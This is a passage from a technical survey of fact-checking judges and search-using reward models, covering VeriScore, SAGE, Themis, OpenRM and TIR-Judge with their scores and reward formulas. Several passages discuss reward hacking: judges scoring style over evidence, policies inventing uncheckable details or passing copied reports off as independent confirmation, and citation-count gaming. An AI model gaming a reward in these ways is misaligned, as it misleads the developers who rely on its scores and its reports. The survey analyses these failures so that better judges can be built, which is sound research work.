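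Splitting an answer into claims also requires deciding what counts as a claim. FActScore and SAFE try to check everything, including statements that no source could settle, such as "Leonard's photographs capture the spirit of jazz". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) checks only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail about time, place and identity to look it up in a reliable source. "Herman Leonard opened a studio in Greenwich Village in 1948" would qualify, but "He opened it in 1948" would not. VeriScore then uses each claim unchanged as the search query, so no model has to write one.

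The score combines accuracy with coverage. If the answer contains A verifiable claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision P = S / A

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and F1 is 0 if S is 0. K is the number of correct claims that one would expect from a good answer in that subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, estimates K as the median number of supported claims in the answers that different models gave in the same area.

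The choice of K has a large effect on which answers score well. The table uses made-up numbers with K set to 36.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Long | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The long answer scores higher even though it has 24 unsupported claims and the short one has only two. Scoring on precision alone would reverse the order, but it would also give a perfect score to an answer that makes only one safe claim. This trade-off matters when VeriScore serves as a training reward.

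Claim-by-claim checking would have caught the wrong birth year in the answer about Sherwood Stewart, but it can miss errors in the connections between claims. For example, an answer might say that Leonard opened a studio and that this led him to photograph jazz musicians. If the splitting step keeps only the two events, the model never checks whether one led to the other. Any claim that the splitting step overlooks also goes unchecked. A true but irrelevant claim counts as much as an important one.

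Chen, Asai and colleagues use the third design, which retrieves evidence once for the whole answer and looks only for contradictions. Because the judge evaluates the whole answer at once, it can detect a false connection between two claims. The researchers chose this design mainly for speed, and report two to four times the throughput of claim-by-claim checking.

The method's weak point is that the judge may lack the evidence it needs. Chen, Asai and colleagues collect and store web pages for each prompt before training, using an existing response as the search query. The policy's answer only determines which chunks the system picks from those pages. If the policy invents a second studio in Chicago and the existing response doesn't mention Chicago, the stored pages may not mention it either. Chen, Asai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but expect the stored pages to expose most wrong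 answers.

Using a long answer as a single query can also miss evidence about individual claims. If the answer makes fifty claims, BM25 ranks a passage that refutes one date against passages that match the other forty-nine claims. For comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues also ran VeriScore on the stored pages, with four chunks of 256 tokens for each claim. For fifty claims, that gives up to about 51,000 tokens of evidence, some of it repeated, compared with about 4,000 for the whole-answer check.

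The designs also differ in what happens when the search finds nothing relevant.

| | SAGE | VeriScore | Chen, Asai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the queries | The judging model writes them | Each claim is a query | The question and answer form one query |
| Searches for an answer with 50 claims | 3 | 50 | 1, within stored pages |
| Result | One verdict on the answer | A score from the share and number of supported claims | One verdict on the answer |
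| When the evidence is silent | The judge may rely on memory | The claim counts as unsupported | The answer passes |

An obscure claim is therefore likely to fail under VeriScore and pass under the contradiction check, whether or not it is true. Neither rule is right in general. VeriScore's rule discourages the policy from saying anything that is hard to look up, while the contradiction rule lets it invent details that nobody has written about.

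Some systems mix these designs. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) fix the order of the stages but let the model decide what to do in each. Given a claim, the model writes up to five questions to help check it, searches for evidence on each, answers the questions from what it finds, and then chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence or conflicting evidence. The last two mean that the search did not settle the matter. A developer who used such a judge for training would still have to decide what reward to give for each of those two verdicts.

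With Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the system chose the right verdict for 70.3% of the claims in AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by people. It scored 46.4% on a stricter measure, which also requires its questions and answers to resemble those the annotators wrote. In about a third of the cases with the right verdict, the recorded evidence therefore didn't match well enough. Some of these verdicts may have been lucky, while others may rest on good evidence that differs from the annotators', since the score compares wording.

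### What the answer is compared with

SAGE, SAFE and VeriScore check whether an answer is true, using whatever pages a search returns. People sometimes also call two easier tasks "fact-checking" or "grounding".

In the easier tasks, the text to check against has already been chosen. If an answer comes with citations, for example, a judge can check whether the cited pages support it, but this doesn't establish that the answer is true. An answer that wrongly dates Leonard's studio to 1950 would pass if it cited a careless blog post with the same date, and an answer with the right year would fail if it linked to the wrong page. Training a policy on citation checks alone therefore rewards it for finding sources that agree with its answers, whether or not those sources are reliable.

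Comparing the answer with a reference is simpler still, and is the most dependable of the three checks when a correct reference exists. But references go out of date. One of SAGE's examples is a question about the last perfect game in baseball. The answer being checked named Félix Hernández, who pitched one in 2012. It would have matched a reference written in 2015, but SAGE found that Domingo Germán had pitched another in 2023 and rejected the answer.

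Researchers still need reference answers to find out how good a searching judge is. They test it on questions with known answers, hide those answers from it, and check its verdicts against them.

### How well SAGE agrees with people

Badshah and colleagues drew 300 random questions from each of several datasets. HotpotQA requires combining facts from more than one source, AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions with several valid answers, Natural Questions comes from real Google queries, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered the questions, and each also judged answers with and without search. The paper's tables mislabel GPT-4o-mini as GPT-4o, a larger model. All three models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between judging with and without search is still informative.

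Three graduate researchers graded the answers to the HotpotQA and AmbigQA questions, 1,800 in all, and the majority decided. The main measure of agreement with them is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judge and the people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if the judge assigned its verdicts at random. Suppose people pass half of the answers and a judge passes 80%. They would agree on 50% of the answers by chance. If they agree on 70%, kappa is 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

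The table shows kappa for GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The last column is for a simple rule that passes an answer if its words overlap enough with the reference answer.

| Answers written by | Questions | From memory | With SAGE | Word overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | AmbigQA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | HotpotQA | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AmbigQA | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
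| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | AmbigQA | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | HotpotQA | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Kappa rose in all 18 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset, although the smallest rise was only from 0.58 to 0.66. In five of the six rows above, SAGE agreed with the human annotators better than the word-overlap rule did, even though only the rule had the reference answer. The annotators treated the reference answers as the main standard, so the figures largely measure whether SAGE can reconstruct the reference, including any mistakes in it.

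Most of the errors the judges made from memory came from accepting wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini passed 77% of its own HotpotQA answers without search and 48% with it. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 86% of the same answers without search and 50% with it. Without search, either judge would have rewarded a policy for most of its wrong answers during training.

Search made less difference on TriviaQA, whose questions tend to be about well-known facts. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged GPT-3.5-turbo's answers, it passed 82% from memory and 78% with search. The answers' average word overlap with the references was 81%, so on this rough measure the judge did slightly better without search. The same was true for the other two models' answers. Nobody graded the TriviaQA answers by hand, and a pass rate can look right even when the individual verdicts are wrong, so these results show no benefit from search but are only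 weak evidence that it did harm.

Badshah and colleagues also tested which parts of the loop matter. In one version, the system searched with the original question instead of a query written by the model. They report macro F1 for this test, which is the average of the F1 for answers that people passed and the F1 for answers that they failed. Over the six rows of the table above, GPT-4o-mini's average macro F1 was 0.66 from memory, 0.82 when it searched with the original question, and 0.87 with SAGE's own queries. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from having search results at all. The model's own queries helped most on AmbigQA, where GPT-4o-mini's score on its own answers rose from 0.84 to 0.96.

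This is a good argument for a fixed retrieval pipeline when questions are short. It doesn't apply to long answers, because "Tell me about Herman Leonard's life and work" is a poor query for checking any one of fifty claims in the answer.

More searching eventually made the verdicts worse. Agreement generally improved through the third round and fell in the fourth for every answering model. Badshah and colleagues suspect that the additional results were mostly repetitive or irrelevant and distracted the judge.

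### Measurements from 2026

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the same three researchers (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) later tested newer judges on larger samples, with 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. One of the datasets, PopQA, has many questions about little-known people and things. Each judge searches once, using the question as the query, and reads the top three results. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts by the smallest and largest of the four judges on answers that Qwen3-8B wrote.

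| Questions | Qwen3-4B, memory | Qwen3-4B, search | Qwen3-14B, memory | Qwen3-14B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 68 | 79 | 78 | 86 |
| Natural Questions | 52 | 71 | 61 | 77 |
| HotpotQA | 54 | 69 | 67 | 78 |
| PopQA | 47 | 84 | 65 | 88 |

Search improved accuracy in all 32 combinations tested, by 3 to 44 points. On every dataset, the 4-billion-parameter judge with search beat the 14-billion-parameter judge without it. The gains were largest on PopQA, where some judges scored below chance without search, and smallest on TriviaQA. This fits the earlier results for Gemini, since search can add little when the judge could already answer the question without it.

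Judges that used search were less accurate when they graded a stronger model. With search, Qwen3-14B graded answers by Llama 3.1 70B with 82% accuracy on TriviaQA and between 72% and 77% on the other three datasets. This is a concern for training, where the policy is supposed to improve while the judge stays the same. Another language model labeled each answer by comparing it with the references, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

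A grader that searches the live web may also retrieve different evidence from month to month. Badshah and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA and HotpotQA searches about three months later. On average, fewer than half of the pages found by either search for a question were found by both. But Qwen3-8B's error rate on TriviaQA only fell from 16% to 15%, evidently because different pages can support the same verdict when a fact is widely reported.

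All of these judges are small. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested much stronger ones, including GPT-5.2, on the narrower task of deciding whether a source supports a claim. These judges agreed with one human annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims, and with a second annotator on a higher share of a separate set. The two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Strong judges therefore come close to the level of agreement between humans when they are given the evidence, but this test doesn't measure how well they find it.

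## How reward models are trained to search

SAGE's judging model was not trained to search, and DeepSeek-V3.1's small gain from search tools showed that a prompt alone doesn't ensure that a model searches well. Developers have therefore tried training judges to search, either by having them imitate recorded examples of good searches, as in Themis, or by letting them try their own searches and rewarding those that end in a correct verdict, as in OpenRM.

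### Themis: imitating recorded tool use

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes Themis, a reward model with seven tools: a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Wikipedia search and Google search. Themis reads a question and one answer, then writes a trace in a fixed order. It starts with a thought about whether it needs a tool, then writes an action that names the tool and gives its input. A program runs the tool and inserts the result, called the observation. After one or more such rounds, Themis writes a rationale that sums up what the results imply about the answer. A final layer turns the whole trace into a scalar score.

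In one example, an answer to a word problem gives 60 − (2 × 12) as 34. Themis checks each calculation with the calculator, detects this error, and judges the final total to be wrong as a result.

GPT-4 wrote most of the training traces. It first invented a wrong answer wherever the source data had only a right one, then wrote the thoughts and actions. People ran the tools and recorded the observations, and GPT-4 then wrote the rationale. Li and colleagues discarded traces with invalid formats, failed tool calls or more than three steps. This left about 13,600 training questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

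The training loss adds imitation to the usual comparison of scores:

L_total = L_RM + α · ( Σ_t [ L_tool(t) + β · L_observation(t) ] + ω · L_rationale )

L_RM is the Bradley–Terry loss on the scores of the two answers. The other terms are ordinary next-token losses, which are low when the model gives a high probability to the recorded text. L_tool(t) covers the model's decision to call a tool at step t, L_observation(t) covers the tool's result, and L_rationale covers the model's summary. Li and colleagues set α to 1. Setting it to 0 would leave a plain scalar reward model. The switches β and ω are each 0 or 1.

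Themis is trained to predict observations, even though a program supplies them. Setting β to 0, which removes observations from the loss, lowered its average accuracy from 93.3% to 90.9%. Almost all of the drop came from questions that need two tools in a row, such as what the weather will be a given number of days after a date. Several later recipes leave tool outputs out of the loss so that the judge doesn't memorise them.

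The table shows how often Themis and a scalar model each scored the preferred answer higher. Both were built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model and trained on the combined data for all the tools.

| Tool the question calls for | Scalar model | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Weather | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Calendar, then weather | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| Code interpreter | 88.4 | 99.5 |
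| Calculator | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Translator | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Wikipedia search | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Google search | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| All pairs | 75.6 | 93.3 |

About two thirds of the overall gain comes from translation, where the scalar model did worse than guessing. Without the 300 translation pairs, the averages would be about 86% for the scalar model and 94% for Themis. The two search tools contributed nothing to the gain. Themis got two more of the 284 Wikipedia pairs right than the scalar model did, but ten fewer of the 134 Google pairs.

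### Why search gained so little

Li and colleagues attribute the Google result to the data. They say the questions were hard to learn because they came from varied sources, especially Reddit, and overlapped in subject with those for the other tools. They suggest cleaner data and more careful human annotation.

Ten pairs are also too few to show that search did harm, and Themis outscored the scalar model in other runs. When Li and colleagues trained on the Google data alone, Themis scored 76.1% and the scalar model 65.1%. After training on more data, they scored 69.5% and 66.7% on a larger test of about 2,400 pairs from the same source. The best estimate is therefore a gain of around three points, far below the 16 points gained with each of the calendar and weather tools.

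How the labels were made probably explains much of this difference. For a weather question, Li and colleagues took the right answer from the weather service and altered it to produce the wrong one. When Themis queries the same service, it gets the right answer and only has to compare it with the answers it is judging. A score of 100% shows that it has learned to call the tool and read the result.

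The Google pairs come from a collection in which people chose between two long answers to open questions. The judge cannot look up their preferences on the web, so it has to choose which claims to check, find pages about them, and weigh what it finds against each answer's clarity and completeness.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is why people still vouch for supply-side economics, and the answer mainly defines the theory. Themis searches for "What is Supply-Side economics?", finds nearly the same definition, labels the answer's accuracy "unquestionable" and gives it a very high score. Li and colleagues count this as a success, although the search only confirmed the definition and didn't address why the theory still has supporters.

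To use a calculator or a calendar, a judge mostly needs to learn when to call the tool and what to enter, and it can learn both well from recorded traces. To use search, it must also learn to recognise irrelevant pages and recover from poor queries, but filtered traces contain few examples of either. Li and colleagues blanked out 1% of the observations at random during training, which prepares the model for a tool that returns nothing but not for one that returns misleading results.

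### OpenRM: learning from the verdict

Hu and colleagues object to imitation because a judge that copies fixed traces may not work well on new questions. OpenRM instead learns from preference labels, without any recorded searches. Its starting point is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general 7-billion-parameter model. The model reads a question with two answers, and at any point in its reasoning it can write a query for Wikipedia or for arXiv, an archive of research papers. The system inserts the results and the model continues until it chooses answer A or B. The prompt recommends arXiv for research questions and Wikipedia for everyday ones, and instructs the model to stop searching after two failed attempts.

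For each pair, the judge writes five judgements and GRPO compares their rewards. The reward is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

R_EM and the sign term are both 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. R_tool is 1 if the judge chose a suitable tool and 0 if it didn't, and λ is 0.5. A correct verdict therefore earns 1.5 with a suitable tool and 1 without one, while a wrong verdict always earns 0.

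A made-up group of four judgements shows what the condition does. Two use search and two don't, and one of each kind is right. The table gives each judgement's advantage under OpenRM's reward and two alternatives.

| Judgement | Verdict only | OpenRM | Tool credit always paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched, right | +1.00 | +1.35 | +1.34 |
| Did not search, right | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Searched, wrong | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.45 |
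| Did not search, wrong | −1.00 | −0.96 | −1.34 |

A reward based only on the verdict gives the judge no reason to search in this group. OpenRM's reward is higher for right verdicts that used search, and the same for all wrong verdicts. If the search credit were given regardless of the verdict, searching would also reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict. The effect would be worse if all four verdicts were wrong. OpenRM's rewards would then all be 0 and the judge would learn nothing, but with unconditional credit the two judgements that used search would each get an advantage of +1, so the update would reinforce their wrong verdicts.

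Hu and colleagues trained judges with each alternative, and both failed as expected. The judge rewarded only for its verdict stopped searching, wrote shorter judgements and became noticeably less accurate; they call this "lazy searching". The judge with unconditional credit searched far too much in both training and testing. Raising λ to 1 while keeping the condition gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 89.6% for the standard setting in the same experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

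The tool credit depends on which tool the judge picked, not on whether the query was good, the results were relevant, or the results affected the verdict. A judge that can identify the preferred answer without searching still gets the extra half point for running one search with a suitable tool.

### Too little and too much searching

Rewarding only the outcome doesn't always discourage tool use. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. A model that started from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and was rewarded only for the final answer went from 2.2 tool calls per problem to 6.8. When they subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer, the average number of calls over three benchmarks fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and accuracy was about 1% lower.

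Their analysis suggests why the two experiments came out differently. A model trained for reward should call a tool when

P(right with tool) − P(right from memory) > extra cost of the call / reward for a right answer

If calls carry no penalty, the right-hand side is zero and any improvement in accuracy is enough. Zeng and colleagues had also trained their model on examples of tool use beforehand, so its calls were useful from the start. OpenRM's judge had no such training, and it probably stopped searching because its early searches hardly improved its verdicts. It may have searched badly, or it may have been able to predict the labels without searching. Zeng and colleagues warn that their results, which cover only code and mathematics, may not carry over to search engines.

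*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three reward designs for training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching. A reward for exact matches alone raised the model's average score from 9.2% to about 27%, so rewarding the outcome can be enough to teach some searching. However, this design performed worse than the other two in every run.

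A more precise approach is to measure whether each question needs a search. *SAAS* (2026), also a method for models that answer questions, has the model attempt each question eight times, four with search disabled and four with it enabled. If at least two of the attempts without search succeed, every search call on that question slightly reduces the reward. If none of them succeeds but an attempt with search does, only calls beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer reduce it. Developers could train a judge in the same way, and would also learn which preference pairs a judge can settle without searching.

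*VeriCUA* (2026) trains judges to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges can probe the computer's state before they decide. They first learn to imitate about 1,270 traces from a stronger model, then train with reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the verdict and on whether the judge used at least one probe, so further probes earn no extra reward.

### What OpenRM's accuracy measures

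OpenRM scored 91.3% on 2,000 test pairs made the same way as its training data, compared with 68.0% for RM-R1 after training on the same data without search. Among general models prompted to use tools, Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 63.2%, just ahead of GPT-4o.

OpenRM's lead mostly disappears on pairs from other sources. On RewardBench, it scored 77.7%, and RRM-7B, a judge that doesn't search, scored 78.5%. On PandaLM, another set of human preferences, OpenRM was ahead by 79.4% to 77.7%. Matching RRM-7B is a respectable result, because OpenRM was trained on far less data (27,000 pairs against 420,000 examples). But the comparison may overstate how well OpenRM does against other judges. Hu and colleagues measured 68.3% on RewardBench for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, whereas *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues,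 2026) reports 85.2% for RM-R1 and 82.2% for RRM-7B. If the higher figures are closer to the truth, OpenRM is behind both.

The way Hu and colleagues made their pairs could explain much of the difference between the two kinds of test. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, the preferred one with a source document and the rejected one without it. This produces thousands of labels without human annotators, and the preferred answer should usually be better informed, but having the document also changes how the model writes its answer.

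A sample pair in the paper illustrates this. The question is about a method for sorting French literary texts by genre. Answer A begins with a disclaimer that "the provided information does not discuss" the subject and that the answer will rely on the model's own knowledge. Answer B begins with the name and year of the relevant research competition. A judge that had learned to penalise such disclaimers and favour specific names could pick B, presumably the preferred answer, without checking any claim in either.

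The results for general models show that the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart in at least one area. On the medical pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 without search chose the preferred answer only 33% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so its choices must have depended on some difference between the answers, but in the wrong direction. A judge trained to reverse those choices would score 67% without checking any facts. RM-R1, trained on these labels without search, scored 65%.

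The 33% also casts some doubt on the labels. An answer restricted to one document can be narrower and less useful than one drawn from general knowledge. Nobody checked by hand which answer in each pair was better.

OpenRM scored 91.0% on the medical pairs, although it could search only Wikipedia and arXiv. Wikipedia may cover enough medicine to explain that score. On the Wikipedia pairs, a search might return the page the preferred answer was written from, and the judge could then choose the answer whose wording is closer to that page. Comparing wording in this way does use evidence, but it would help less in grading a policy that writes from memory.

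However, if style alone were enough to predict the labels, RM-R1 should have done better than 68.0% after training on them, unless its training method limited it. Hu and colleagues also had three volunteers rate judgements on 30 cases from each of five datasets, including two that OpenRM had not trained on. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave OpenRM 2.83 for factuality, DeepSeek-V3.1 2.47 and RM-R1 1.73. This suggests that OpenRM's choices are fairly accurate, but not that its searches are the reason.

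In the example the paper showcases, the search seems to have made no difference. The question is how foreign influences have shaped Romania's cultural identity. Answer A describes Hungarian, Austrian, Ottoman and Russian influences in prose, and answer B is a numbered list of Greek, Ottoman, German, French and Italian influences. RM-R1 picks B for its clear structure. Before searching, OpenRM writes that A is more detailed and gives concrete examples. It then searches Wikipedia for "foreign influences on Romanian culture" and finds material on Slavic influences, which it judges consistent with A. It picks A because A is "more detailed and specific".

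The verdict matches the human label, but OpenRM gave the same reason before and after the search. Slavic influence on Romania isn't evidence against anything in answer B, and OpenRM didn't look up any of B's five influences or A's most concrete example, a traditional New Year's Eve dinner. In training, this judgement would have received the full reward of 1.5.

### Separating evidence from style

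A better test would hold the style constant. Researchers could take a paragraph about Herman Leonard and make a copy that changes only the year his studio opens, from 1948 to 1950. They would then show the judge both versions twice, once with a retrieved passage that gives 1948 and once with the same passage altered to give 1950. A judge that uses the evidence should change its verdict when the passage changes, while one that relies on style or memory would not.

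Li and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on Themis. They took cases it had judged correctly and changed the tool's output, for instance from "Sunny" to "Raining", so that the right answer became wrong. Accuracy fell only slightly, which shows that Themis was relying on the weather tool's output. They report no such result for its Google searches, where it would be more informative.

Nobody seems to have published the full test for a judge that learned to search, but some work from 2026 uses parts of it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a simple preference model with four hand-coded features favoured the output of post-trained models over that of base models in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6% of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations. Of those, 856 were ties, so nearly all of the original preference came from counting citations. A language model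 reads far more than four features, so the result can't simply be transferred to OpenRM. But it would be easy to run a similar comparison on pairs with equal length and equally specific details.

*DynaCF* (2026) trains a scalar reward model on altered copies of answers to discourage it from relying on superficial features. The copies are made with fixed rules that change these features while preserving the answer's main content. A judge that searches could train on similar copies.

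*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) comes closest on the retrieval side. It trains a judge, first by imitation and then with GRPO, to grade how well several sources support an answer. When this judge supplies rewards to a policy, the question, the search call and the retrieved documents are frozen and the policy writes only the final answer, so any change must come from how the policy uses the evidence. The researchers also work out the highest grade that a truthful answer could earn from each set of documents. If all the support traces back to one original report, for example, a high grade means either that the judge has made a mistake or that the policy has learned to present copies of the report as independent confirmation.

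A high score on an independent test set would be stronger evidence for OpenRM than its 91.3% on pairs produced by its own data pipeline. One such test, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), compared more than 20 reward models on long answers and found that scalar models generalised better than generative models trained on the same data.

### Judges trained to run code

The most direct way to isolate the tool's effect is to train the same judge twice on the same data, with and without the tool. Xu and colleagues did this for TIR-Judge, which checks answers by writing and running Python code. Code is well suited to measurable requirements, such as a prompt's request for a letter containing at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B, counting without code, found 23 in the first answer and judged that it failed. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of code and found 58.

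TIR-Judge's reward is stricter than OpenRM's. A judgement earns 1 only if the verdict is right, the format is valid, and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. If the verdict is right but another condition fails, it earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns 0. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge gets full credit only if it uses no tools. This trains it to judge some questions without code, although the developers decide which ones by category.

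In the controlled comparison, the judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and following instructions, but slightly less accurate on chat and safety. Training was necessary for the gain. On a set of questions with checkable answers, Qwen3-8B scored 65.5% in pairwise judging without code, 65.7% when prompted to use code, and 75.7% after reinforcement learning. On a test of instruction following, prompting it to use code lowered its score from 61.3% to 52.5%.

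Xu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with and without an initial stage of imitating a stronger model. The versions that skipped imitation alternated reinforcement learning with retraining on their own best judgements, favouring those with the fewest tool calls. On the same checkable questions, these versions scored 2.7 points higher with 8 billion parameters and 5 points higher with 4 billion. Recorded traces from a stronger model are therefore not essential, at least for code.

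Running code helps little with factual questions. On RewardBench 2, the best 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge scored 84.1% on mathematics, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 74.9%, but only 64.8% on factuality, where Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%.

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of running Python from that of the checking procedure. Its verifier, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, checks a solution once from the premises forward and once from the conclusion back, and can run Python. It learns first by imitation and then by GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When choosing the best of 128 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, the original model picked a correct one 72.4% of the time, the verifier without Python 77.4%, and the verifier with Python 79.0%. Python accounts for about a quarter of the gain on MATH-500 and a little over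 two fifths on a set of Chinese university entrance questions.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the verifier web search instead of Python and asked it to judge answers to 150 questions from HotpotQA. It was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the original Qwen3-4B. Training on mathematics and code may therefore help a judge use a search engine without having trained with one. They do not report how the trained verifier performed on these questions without search, so the improvement could also come from more thorough checking, which accounted for most of the improvement on MATH-500.

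## Verdicts reached on incomplete evidence

Even when a judge searches well, the results won't settle every claim, and fact-checking datasets have verdicts for these cases. FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia topics, uses three verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough information. *AVeriTeC* (2023) introduced the collection of 4,568 real-world claims that Yang and colleagues drew on, and it adds a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence. The table uses made-up search results to show how all four verdicts could apply to the claim that Herman Leonard opened his studio in 1948.

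| Verdict | What the retrieved passages contain |
|---|---|
| Supported | They date the studio to 1948. |
| Contradicted ("refuted") | They date the studio to 1950. |
| Conflicting | One gives 1948 and another gives 1950. |
| Undecided ("not enough evidence") | They describe Leonard's photographs but give no date for the studio. |

A judge that can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" must choose one of the two even when the evidence conflicts or is insufficient. A reward of 0 may then mean that a passage gave a different year, or only that no passage mentioned the studio. The policy gets the same update in both cases, although a missing date doesn't show that the answer is wrong. The developer also can't tell from the reward whether to improve the policy, because its answers were contradicted, or the search, because it didn't find enough evidence to decide.

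These verdicts describe how a claim relates to the evidence, not whether the claim is true, and judges easily confuse the two. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, instructs its judge never to treat a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it, and gives three worked examples. Without this rule, a judge marks unmentioned claims as refuted, which inflates the count of false claims.

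Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call evidence sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient to say where Bob was born. The evidence becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Sufficient evidence can still be wrong, because the definition only requires that it support a definitive answer.

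### What it means to find nothing

A judge might reason that the search found nothing against the answer, so the answer is correct. This argument needs four premises:

1. If the answer is false, some page that the search can reach contradicts it.
2. If there is such a page, the search puts the relevant passage in front of the judge.
3. If the judge reads that passage, it recognises the contradiction.
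4. The judge has reported no contradiction.

Only the last premise is certain, so the chance of catching a false answer is the product of the other premises' probabilities. If these are 80%, 85% and 90%, the judge catches about 61% of false answers.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured several of these steps with a 9-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen 3.5 family. They took 128 claims for which annotators had located evidence in Wikipedia, and searched a complete copy of it once per claim. The judge received the full evidence for 109 claims, or 85%. Evidence from the web was much harder to recover. Of 99 AVeriTeC claims whose annotations cite web pages, only 39 had all the cited pages in the stored collection, and the judge received passages from every cited page for only six. Other pages may contain the same facts, so these figures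 probably overstate the problem.

The final verdict was sometimes wrong even when the judge had all the evidence. In a separate test, the researchers searched small collections built from the annotated evidence. The judge received the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, but the final verdict was wrong on 56 of them.

Bayes' rule shows how much a judge can conclude from finding nothing:

P(true | nothing found) = P(nothing found | true) · P(true) / [P(nothing found | true) · P(true) + P(nothing found | false) · P(false)]

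Suppose that half the answers are true, that the judge finds a contradiction for 60% of the false ones, and that it reports a spurious contradiction for 5% of the true ones. Then

P(true | nothing found) = 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 0.70

so finding nothing raises the probability that the answer is true from 50% to only 70%.

If the question is about an obscure person and only a quarter of false answers have a page that contradicts them, the chance of catching a false answer falls to 0.25 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 20%. Finding no contradiction then raises the probability that the answer is true to just 54%. The table also covers a policy that is right only a fifth of the time.

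| Share of false answers caught | True if nothing found (half true beforehand) | True if nothing found (a fifth true beforehand) | True if a contradiction is found (half true beforehand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 83% | 5% |
| 60% | 70% | 37% | 8% |
| 20% | 54% | 23% | 20% |

If retrieval finds a contradiction for 60% of false claims, finding one is much stronger evidence than finding none. A contradiction lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 8%.

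More searching helps if the earlier queries were poor, but not if no relevant page exists. For the obscure person, perfect retrieval and perfect reading would raise the catch rate only from about 20% to 25%. The probability that a claim is true when the search finds nothing would rise only from 54% to 56%.

### Two default rules

A judge that can only accept or reject a claim needs a default for when the evidence doesn't settle it. VeriScore in effect uses "reject unless supported", and Chen, Asai and colleagues use "accept unless contradicted". The table shows what both rules give for three claims. The two about Leonard are made-up examples. The third comes from Badshah and colleagues, who tested SAGE on a question about which tournament Michelle Yeoh's co-star in the film "Wing Chun" had won several times.

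| Claim | What the search found | Reject unless supported | Accept unless contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonard's first assistant was a neighbour's son. | Nothing about assistants | Fails, even if true | Passes, even if invented |
| Leonard never had a studio in Chicago. | Pages about his studios elsewhere | Fails, even if true | Passes, even if false |
| The co-star is Donnie Yen, who won a wushu tournament. | Yen's part in the film, but not his titles | Fails | Passes, as "a karate tournament" would |

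SAGE rejected the answer about Yen, which the human annotators had accepted. The search had completed only one step of a two-step question, and the judge failed the answer because the other step was missing.

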